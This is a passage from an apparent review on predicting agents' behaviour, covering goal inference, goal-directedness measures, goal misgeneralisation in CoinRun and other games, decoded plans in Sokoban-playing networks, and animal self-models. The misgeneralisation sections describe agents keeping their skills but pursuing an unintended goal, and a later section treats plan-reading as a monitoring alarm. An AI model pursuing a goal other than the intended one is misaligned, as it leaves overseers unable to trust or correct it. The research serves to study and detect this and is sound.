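Behaviour alone never determines a unique reward. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal, but an observer can exclude it. Two rewards that recommend the same actions in every situation the observer has seen, but different actions elsewhere, are a much worse problem. In the corridor, the treat was always in cell 5, so the observer can't tell whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the treat or for reaching the cell. Watching for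 longer doesn't help unless somebody moves the treat.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who has seen an agent act competently in several environments can put tighter limits on what it will do in a new one. They also prove that if an agent learns that part of its environment has changed in a way nobody can specify, its past behaviour does not rule out any action. Even in a familiar environment, they show, an agent's behaviour can never reveal whether its decisions are fair according to its own world model, under one common definition of fairness. By that definition, a decision about a patient is fair if the patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

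An observer can also train a network to predict an agent's behaviour without assigning the agent an explicit goal. "Machine Theory of Mind" (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) trained a network to watch simulated agents in small grid worlds and forecast their next moves and the objects they would collect. By watching many different agents, the network learned how agents generally behave and how to adjust its forecasts after seeing a few episodes from a new one. Some agents could see only nearby cells. The network learned that if an object moved while such an agent could not see it, the agent would probably still head for the old position. An observer would naturally say that the agent had a false belief. The network needed no access to the agents' inner states, and the agents needed no self-model, but training required many similar agents.

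### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a system pursues a goal by how much the goal helps an observer predict it. Their measure for a known goal is

MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

where *P*_β is the prediction of the maximum-entropy model. The measure has the same form as agency gain, except that the predictions that improve are the observer's.

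In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes some mistakes does best by giving a probability of 0.8 to its going towards the cheese. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, since both are equally predictable from where the cheese is. A mouse that moved at random would score zero.

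When the observer does not know the goal, the method searches for the goal that best predicts the policy's behaviour, which may not be the goal the policy optimises. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then enlarged the rewarded area to make the task easier. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies would now do well by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a goal that covered only those squares predicted this better than the true reward did. Describing these policies by their best-fitting goal would therefore have made their actual goal sound narrower than it was.

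MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough. The score also depends on which variables the observer considers as possible goals. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so there is little point in measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it produces. The score also applies only to the situations in which the agent was observed. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places.

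Later measures try to avoid some of these problems. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) separate willingness from ability. They estimate a language model's abilities in controlled settings, and use these estimates to work out how well it could do on a larger task if it used its abilities fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that goal-directedness in this sense is measurably distinct from performance and generalises across tasks.

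In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this in toy environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which optimised policies tended to avoid.

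### When the inferred goal is wrong

An agent can appear to pursue the intended goal throughout training and then pursue something else when its environment changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used simple video games in which a program generates many levels. In one, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

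Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than its training reward.

The number of coins collected can hide this failure, because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

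Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, which had learned to go to a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A third was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

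The agents-and-devices calculation does not detect this problem and isn't meant to. Langosco and colleagues applied it to a grid in which the goal had moved. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had only memorised a route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. An observer could therefore correctly say that the misdirected policy was pursuing a goal, and could infer which one by watching it after the change. But from the training episodes alone, the observer could not tell whether the policy was heading for the goal itself or for the place where it had always been.

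An observer who knows roughly how the learned goal relates to the intended one can still draw some conclusions. Bellot and colleagues return to their AI doctor and suppose it pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official marker in at least 90 per cent of cases where the marker indicates that a patient is healthy. They calculate the lowest value the AI could place on one treatment relative to the other, on a scale where −1 means the observer knows nothing. This limit drops from −0.4 to −0.64 for one treatment and from −0.8 to −0.82 for the other. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions of health are related, both limits drop to −1.

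More varied training makes the intended goal easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere.

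*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why such levels may have too little influence on training if they are very rare. If one level in a thousand has the coin in an unusual place, an agent that ignores coins loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's expected regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible result, on the levels where that shortfall is largest. Ignoring the coin then leads to high regret however rare those levels are. The paper proves that an agent can be approximately optimal under the ordinary objective and still have the wrong goal, and that the minimax objective prevents this. The developer still has to make sure that levels which distinguish the two goals are available for training.

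### Whether a self-model would have helped

A self-model might have helped the developers of the CoinRun agent predict what it would do when the coin was not at the right-hand end, but only if it described the agent's policy accurately for such levels. A readable variable for the agent's position would have shown its location but not its goal. Even a model of the policy could have been wrong for the same reason as the developers if the agent had learned it from its own training episodes, because "I go to the coin" and "I go to the right-hand end" would have fitted those episodes equally well.

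The CoinRun agent did have a component that made forecasts about its own future. It was trained with an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward the agent would go on to collect. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but a coin made no discernible difference. Running this test before deployment would have given a developer good reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing coins.

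The critic was less useful for predicting what the agent would do instead. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there or come back. The actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic is not strictly a self-model, but the result illustrates a risk for self-models too, which is that two parts of an agent can learn from the same episodes and still generalise differently.

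A self-model that ran the agent's actual policy on an imagined level would not have this problem. But a developer with access to the policy could do the same, either on a real level with the coin moved or in a learned world model. The developer needed to think of moving the coin. An explicit self-model would have been most useful if a developer could read a general rule from it, such as "go right, whether or not the coin is there", without already knowing what to test.

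### Whether there is a fact about an agent's goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason they give is that goals can be specified in endless detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now or just relief from hunger, and there is no general way to decide between these. If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Calculations that include such mutual guessing quickly become intractable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

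They do not think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from inner states, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour and researchers more often look at activations. Xu and Rivera, for example, used activations to distinguish language models trained on every word of a text from models trained on only a few, though it is debatable whether that is a difference in goals.

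One reply is Dennett's own view, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt, that an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict what it will do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as users make their assumptions clear and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

For developers this reply is mostly good enough. The difference between wanting this piece of cheese and wanting any cheese matters to them only if it could lead to different behaviour, and then they can test for it. But successful predictions justify a description only for situations similar to those where someone has tested it. "It wants the coin" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour well throughout training but failed once the coin was elsewhere. "It goes to the wall" still worked after that change but failed when the agent could pass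 through the wall, while "it goes right" worked in both cases. A developer who describes an agent by its goal should therefore also say in which situations they have tested that description.

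## Reading future actions from the inner states of game-playing agents

An agent that plans works out some of its actions before it takes them, so a developer with access to its inner state may be able to read those actions in advance instead of inferring them from outside. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game. Nobody built a self-model into these agents, but some of them appear to represent their own future actions.

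### Why Sokoban requires planning

In Sokoban, a character walks around a walled warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. Researchers usually study a version with a playable area of eight by eight squares, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The character cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that computer scientists know of no general method that stays fast as the levels grow.

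Suppose a dead-end corridor has a target at its entrance, and a second box and target at its far end. An agent near the entrance can immediately push a box onto the first target and earn a reward. But that box then blocks the corridor, and the agent can never reach the second box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box aside, push the second box onto the far target, and then come back for the first. An agent that responds only to what is next to it will take the early reward and block the corridor.

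### Predicting planners and non-planners

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban and compared how well a separate network could predict each of them. MuZero and Thinker both plan with a learned world model. MuZero simulates many sequences of moves using a fixed, hand-designed search procedure, then plays whichever opening move it tried most often in those simulations. Thinker learns how to use its world model. The third agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no world model and no built-in search. It passes each observation through its layers several times before it moves. It plays better with extra passes, so its inventors argued that it had learned to plan. IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning agent, has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

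Chung and colleagues recorded 50,000 steps of each trained agent's play to train the predictors, and another 10,000 to test them. Each predictor predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. One predictor received only the board and the agent's current action as input. Another also received part of the agent's inner state. This was the most-visited simulated sequence for MuZero, all the simulated sequences for Thinker, and the activations of certain layers for DRC and IMPALA.

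Access to the plan raised the accuracy of predicting all five of MuZero's actions from 40 to 87 per cent. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83 to 97 per cent. Predictions for Thinker improved by a similar amount. Even a perfect reading of MuZero's plan would leave some errors, because MuZero searches again before every move and may choose a different sequence.

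Part of this gain may come from the world model's predictions of future boards, which each simulated sequence includes alongside MuZero's intended actions. The first predictor had to compute those boards without the world model. To measure how much the intended actions contribute, researchers would have to give both predictors the same world model but only one of them the intended actions.

For DRC and IMPALA, the activations improved action predictions moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or that they may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation seems more likely for IMPALA. The version in this experiment has no memory and always takes its most probable action, and Sokoban involves no chance, so the current board determines its next five moves. Its activations cannot add information about those moves beyond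 what the board provides, but they can make the moves easier to predict.

Chung and colleagues also had the predictors forecast whether the agent would stand on a certain blue square within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game. Plans again helped a great deal, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because these agents had learned to ignore a colour that never affected their reward. The planners' world models did include the blue square, because Chung and colleagues had trained them to reproduce the whole picture. A developer who wants a warning about something the reward leaves out, such as damage to a bystander's property, may therefore not find it in the agent's activations.

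### Running the agent in a learned world

Chung and colleagues also tried predicting DRC and IMPALA by running each agent's policy for five steps in a learned world model of Sokoban and giving the predictor a record of this imagined episode. The resulting predictions were better than those for MuZero and Thinker from their plans, for both actions and events, even though IMPALA had no plan to read.

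Simulation worked so well because the world model was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues then made accurate modelling harder in three ways. They shrank the model, randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, and displayed the character up to one square from its true position. Predictors that read plans generally lost less accuracy on actions than those that relied on simulation.

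This is plausible because a planner can still choose sensible moves if its model gets the rewards roughly right but the imagined boards wrong. An agent inside a bad simulation, however, encounters boards unlike any it trained on (the shrunken model let a box pass through a wall), and may act in ways it never would in the real game. Neither method was consistently better at predicting events. The comparison is less certain than the main result because Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for each of these conditions.

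Simulation has practical drawbacks too. The model has to produce the same kind of input the agent receives, which is feasible for a board of coloured squares but much harder for the camera images of a self-driving car. Simulating a planner is more demanding, because the simulated agent looks ahead from every position it reaches. If it plans five steps ahead, a five-step forecast needs a model that stays accurate for ten steps.

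### A plan laid out on the board

Chung and colleagues left open whether DRC's activations contained a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues found a plan in the activations of a DRC agent (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The agent has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It runs three ticks before each move, and each tick updates all three layers.

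Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent tracks, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to wait until the end of an episode to fill them in.

Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to give these answers from the agent's memory. The smallest probes use only the 32 numbers for a single square and have 160 parameters, far too few to solve a level. Since the answer for most squares is "never", a probe that always gave this answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and which reach 1 for a perfect probe. In the agent's second layer,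 the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of box pushes, and between 0.82 and 0.83 for the agent's own steps.

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square, and it scored zero for three of the four directions. This baseline is easy to beat, because one empty square doesn't show whether the agent will walk across it. With a patch of three by three squares, the baseline score rose to about 0.4 for box pushes, while probes on the agent's memory reached at least 0.93. So the agent has computed something about the future that is hard to see on the board. The comparison does not rule out that a powerful predictor could compute the same thing from the board alone.

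When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths developed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box or another path, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, although pushing it there would have shut the agent out of part of the level. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route around the corridor. In another level, the arrows initially led two boxes to the same target, and the plan for one of them then switched to a different target.

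The plans also responded to changes in the level. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a different route. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the plan changed in some cases but not in others.

Plans decoded early are less reliable than those decoded later, because the agent may still revise them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions. They also built levels with the corridor trap described above. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra time, but it had to stand still for three steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. This makes sense if a path has to grow backward from the far end of the corridor before the agent can detect that it must not block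 the entrance.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan that the probes read, Bush and colleagues changed the plan to see how the agent would act. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and it took the short one when they didn't intervene. They then altered its memory to represent the squares on the short path as ones it would never step on, and the first square of the long path as a step in the right direction.

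The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30 per cent of cases. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a needlessly long route. They succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. The decoded plans changed as well, so the agent seems to have formed and followed a different plan.

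Similar changes could also improve the agent's play. It solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap unless it had extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues wrote an appropriate step or push into its memory, and it then solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on standard difficult levels rather than specially designed ones. Their probe for box pushes correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps ahead. Overwriting the planned push had the intended effect in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without making the level obviously unsolvable. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7 and 21 per cent. In most cases, once the researchers stopped interfering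 with a bad plan, the network formed a better one and followed it.

The difference between boxes and steps suggests that the agent mainly plans where the boxes will go. In Sokoban, a box's route largely determines where the agent must walk, though the agent often has several paths to get behind the box. A developer can therefore predict which box will go where more confidently than how the agent will walk there.

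### Why the agent walks in circles

DRC sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step incurs a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that these loops give the network time to finish its plan. An outside observer might describe them as confusion, or as a flaw that more training would remove.

Most loops occurred within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan was less accurate at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68. It also improved faster during loops than at other times. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with standing still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then took exactly the same steps as it would have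 taken after the loop, for at least 30 steps.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained new agents that could choose to do nothing, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often these agents waited instead of walking in a loop. Some loops may still be accidental, but most are better described as the agent gaining time than as the agent being lost. The first description also led to correct predictions about what would happen when the agent got time in other ways.

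### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went from decoding DRC's plan to explaining how the network makes it. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, one in each of 32 "channels", so a channel is like a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and found that 59 carried parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square down. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan without a probe.

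The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to combine the square's value with those of its neighbours. The process has four parts, which overlap in time:

1. Some kernels respond to the picture of the level and activate the first squares of possible paths next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend these paths one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
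3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. These values can also spread back along the path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. Where paths in different directions compete for the same square, each weakens the others until the strongest one is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the third part by making the negative values at a wall positive. In their example, the network then kept the blocked path and planned to push the box straight through the wall. When they erased the memory of the 59 path channels at each step, the network solved 58 per cent fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by about 10 per cent. Four more networks, trained independently, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

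Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than changing its memory with probes. Changing the box channels had the intended effect in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53 and 21 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

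Knowing the mechanism helped explain a failure outside the training conditions. The 2024 study had found that DRC solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on all larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues traced failures on large levels to the path channels, where the plan's activity faded as the path grew. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. A record of DRC's successes on ordinary levels would, by itself, have given little reason to expect a limit at 15.

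DRC seems to favour the route that its network completes first. This is normally the shortest route, because paths grow at a fixed rate, so an observer would say that the agent prefers short routes. But when Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, it chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

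Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search, in the sense of comparing several plans by their expected results. Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network did not search. Their later work suggests that the strength of a path's activation partly serves as such an estimate. The remaining gaps in the account matter more for forecasting than this disagreement does. The account does not explain when the agent will leave one box halfway and turn to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

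### Chess and other networks

DRC is unusually convenient to study because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a more common type of network, and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Erik Jenner and colleagues had already found evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess-playing network, in 2024. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, that look-ahead covers only a few steps, far fewer than the 50 over which researchers can predict DRC's box pushes. Bush and colleagues add that the work did not examine whether the network could plan more broadly. Other researchers have found predictions of future words in language models that write poetry. These studies make it less likely that plans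 inside networks are peculiar to Sokoban, but each describes one mechanism, and none gives developers a general way to read a network's future actions from its inner states.

### Whether a decoded plan is a self-model

DRC's plan includes where the agent itself will step. If a model of one's own future choices can count as a self-model, there is a good case that the plan is one. A developer can locate the plan, read it, overwrite part of it and see the agent behave accordingly, which is the standard that the corridor robot's "cell 3" variable had to meet. The network also maintains its plan from one move to the next, whereas the can-collecting robot did not maintain its battery reading.

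The network may also use its plan to predict its own results. Like the CoinRun agent, DRC has a critic that estimates future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the squares on the planned paths. The agent's behaviour also depends on the state of its own planning, since it tends to delay by moving in loops when its plan is unfinished.

The opposing view is that researchers have found a route and labelled it as the agent's. The positions of railway points predict a train's path because they help to cause it, but they are not the train's model of itself. DRC's plan may predict the agent's steps for the same reason, and the word "agent" may come only from the labels that the researchers used to train their probes.

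Several findings support this second reading. Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with no character in them, and it still planned routes from boxes to targets, so the plan can exist without a character on the board to carry it out. They also trained probes to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The map contains the places the agent will go, but apparently no simple list of which action it will take at each step.

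To turn the map into an action, the network has to combine the route with the agent's current position. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that do this by selecting the planned move at the agent's square. So the network represents the agent's location, but it can get this from the picture of the board at every step. Since nothing else in Sokoban moves by itself, the network never has to distinguish its own movements from anyone else's.

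A better test could add a second character that looks the same but follows a different policy. If the network kept separate maps for the two characters and used only one map to choose its actions, it would have something that marks one future as its own. Chess comes closer to this test, because any line of play alternates between the network's moves and its opponent's. But a network could distinguish these by whose turn it is, without representing anything else about itself.

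It would also help to know what the map shows when the agent does something nobody would plan. According to the 2024 study, DRC walks in circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable. A model of the agent's future behaviour should show those circles in advance, whereas a plan for solving the level should show a route that leads nowhere, or no route. The same test would work for an agent whose faulty motor often fails to turn it left. If the agent has had time to learn about the fault, a self-model should include the failures, while a plan might include only the intended turns.

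On the current evidence, "plan" describes the map better than "self-model". The map meets a broad definition of an explicit self-model, because it concerns the agent's future choices and a developer can read it. But researchers have not found anything in it that distinguishes the agent from the route, or that represents how the agent would behave in a different level.

In familiar conditions, reading MuZero's plan predicts its actions with 87 per cent accuracy, whether or not we call the plan a self-model. The name matters when the agent departs from its plan. A developer who takes the plan for a self-model would expect it to include the agent's lapses as well as its intentions, and would not anticipate any lapse it omits. A developer who regards it as a plan would know to estimate separately how often the agent abandons its plans or fails to carry them out.

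### What a developer would need elsewhere

The Sokoban probes worked because researchers guessed correctly which concepts to look for. The failed search for "the action in *n* steps" shows that a reasonable guess can be wrong. In a less orderly task, a developer might make many wrong guesses without knowing whether there was a plan to find. Direct reading of the channels reduces but does not eliminate this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect each channel by hand and could not interpret 21 of the 96. Their network has about 1.3 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

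These studies also examine fixed policies. A probe learns how a particular network stores its plans, and the correct labels depend on how that network behaves. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of the agent to track its plans over the course of training. A developer whose agent keeps learning after deployment would have to keep testing the old probes against new records of its behaviour.

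Even a good predictor may be hard to use as an alarm. Chung and colleagues warn that a false forecast of a dangerous action could lead someone to shut down an agent unnecessarily. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every thousand stretches of activity, and the predictor gives a false warning in 1 per cent of the safe ones. Even if it catches every dangerous action, it will give about ten false alarms for each correct one.

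A decoded plan applies only to the agent's current situation. Before the CoinRun agent took a step, a map like DRC's would have shown its planned path running past the coin, but only in a level where somebody had moved the coin.

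## What self-representation adds in animals, and how far behaviour is predictable without it

Animals, unlike the DRC network in Sokoban, constantly have to work out whether they or the world caused a change. When a fly turns left, its surroundings slide to the right across its eyes, just as they would if the fly stayed still and the surroundings moved right.

### How a fly discounts its own movement

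Flies and fish reflexively turn to follow a moving scene, which keeps the image on their eyes steady. Without some correction, this reflex would undo every deliberate turn, because turning also moves the image. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain makes this correction using a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy.

*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the experiment behind the proposal. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal motion the fly saw. Once the fly began to move in either direction, it kept circling. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the fly moved more or less normally in the dark. The circling therefore probably came from what it saw and not from an injury.

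Suppose, for example, that a fly turns left at 30 degrees per second. If the surroundings are still, the image moves right at 30 degrees per second. The efference copy leads the brain to expect this motion and subtract it, which leaves nothing for the reflex to respond to, so the turn goes ahead. If the surroundings also drift right at 10 degrees per second, the image moves right at 40. Subtracting the expected 30 leaves the 10 caused by the surroundings, and the reflex follows that motion.

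With the head rotated, the same left turn moves the image at −30 degrees per second. The brain still expects +30, so the remainder is −30 − 30 = −60. A fly with a normal head would register the same value if the scene moved left at 60 degrees per second, so the reflex turns the fly further left. That produces more apparent motion to the left, and the fly keeps circling.

The idea that the brain subtracts the visual motion it expects from the fly's own turning fits both observations, that the fly with the rotated head circled and that ordinary flies turn easily. If the brain simply switched the reflex off during voluntary movement, the fly with the rotated head would have turned normally. If the brain made no correction at all, that fly would still have circled, but ordinary flies would struggle to turn.

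Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He rotated one eye of a puffer fish and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual region of the brain, that received input from the rotated eye. Removing the balance organs or other brain regions had no effect. Sperry called the internal signal a "corollary discharge". Researchers now often use the term for any movement-related signal that changes how the brain processes sensation, and keep "efference copy" for a signal that the brain subtracts.

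### From a proposal to identified neurons

In an abstract for the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016), Anmo Kim and colleagues describe a neuron in the fruit fly's visual system that contributes to the turning reflex. The neuron receives a silencing signal whenever the fly makes a rapid turn in flight.

The best-known case is the cricket, whose song is loud enough to interfere with its own hearing. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced the cricket's protection from this interference to a single identified neuron. It fires as the wings close, the stroke that makes the sound, and inhibits the hearing neurons at that moment.

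This neuron has branches in every part of the cricket's central nervous system, so it might have dampened other senses too. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* tested this for the hairs at the cricket's rear that detect moving air. Injecting current to make the neuron fire had no effect on a wind-sensitive cell. But during song, that cell was inhibited as the wings opened, before the sound began. The cricket must therefore have a separate pathway that dampens its response to wind.

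A sensation of moving could produce the same inhibition as a copy of the command to move. To tell the two apart, researchers restrain the animal and record the commands its nerves still carry. Fukutomi and Carlson report that in restrained crickets, a wind-sensitive neuron was inhibited whenever the nerve to a leg fired in bursts, even though the cricket was not walking.

None of this requires a concept of self. The subtraction needs only a signal from the eye and a prediction based on the command, and a few components could do it. The brain does not have to represent whose command it was, because it has access only to its own commands. Weakly electric fish show how specialised these signals can be. The fish emit electric pulses and sense how nearby objects distort them, but they also detect pulses from other fish. Their own pulse is therefore useful information in one sensory pathway and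 noise in another, and the brain handles it differently in each. Researchers have found signals that reduce a particular pathway's response when the fish emits a pulse, but these need not amount to a general representation of what the fish itself has caused.

An efference copy is thus a self-model only in a minimal sense. It copies a command the brain has already issued, so it does little to help anyone predict the animal's choices. Knowing that the mechanism exists is more useful, because it explains why the fly with the rotated head moves in circles, which nobody could have learned by watching normal flies. In the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, a pair of neurons in the feeding circuit suppresses withdrawal from touch. Anyone who knows this can predict that a slug touched during a meal will keep eating.

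### The mark test

Research on self-recognition in animals has concentrated on a more demanding ability, recognising oneself in a mirror. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published the mark test, in which a researcher puts a coloured mark on a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or tries to remove the mark only when the mirror is there. Gallup's chimpanzees passed after they had become used to a mirror, but monkeys did not. *Wild recognition* notes that Beulah Amsterdam independently devised the test for children. About 65 per cent of infants pass it by 18 months.

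Before animals pass the mirror test, they usually treat the reflection as another animal. They then make odd, repetitive movements, possibly to check whether the reflection moves with them, and finally use the mirror to inspect themselves.

The most disputed results concern the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but they had stopped by the seventh day. Meanwhile, the fish did unusual things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down. The researchers then injected a brown mark, similar to a parasite, under the skin. Three of the four fish with a mark on the throat scraped their throats against something in the tank after seeing themselves in the mirror. They did not do this with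 a transparent mark or without a mirror.

The journal's editors disclosed that expert reviewers had been divided, and they published a commentary alongside the study. In that commentary, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist de Waal (2019) objected that the injection may have hurt or itched. Rhesus monkeys fail the ordinary test, but those with head implants, which they can presumably feel, use a mirror to groom around the implant. A mark that an animal both feels and sees may therefore be an easier test. De Waal also noted that many fish scrape themselves in the same stereotyped way, and that the wrasse may have thought they were seeing another fish with a parasite. Gallup made a similar objection, according to ScienceAlert's *This Tiny Fish Passed an Intelligence Test That Once Distinguished Great Apes*.

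*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports controls meant to answer the critics. All 14 new fish with the standard brown mark scraped their throats in front of a mirror, and none did without one. When the researchers injected the mark about three millimetres deep instead of less than one, six other fish scraped about equally often with and without a mirror. This suggests that fish scrape at an irritating mark even without a mirror, and that the standard mark does not irritate them much.

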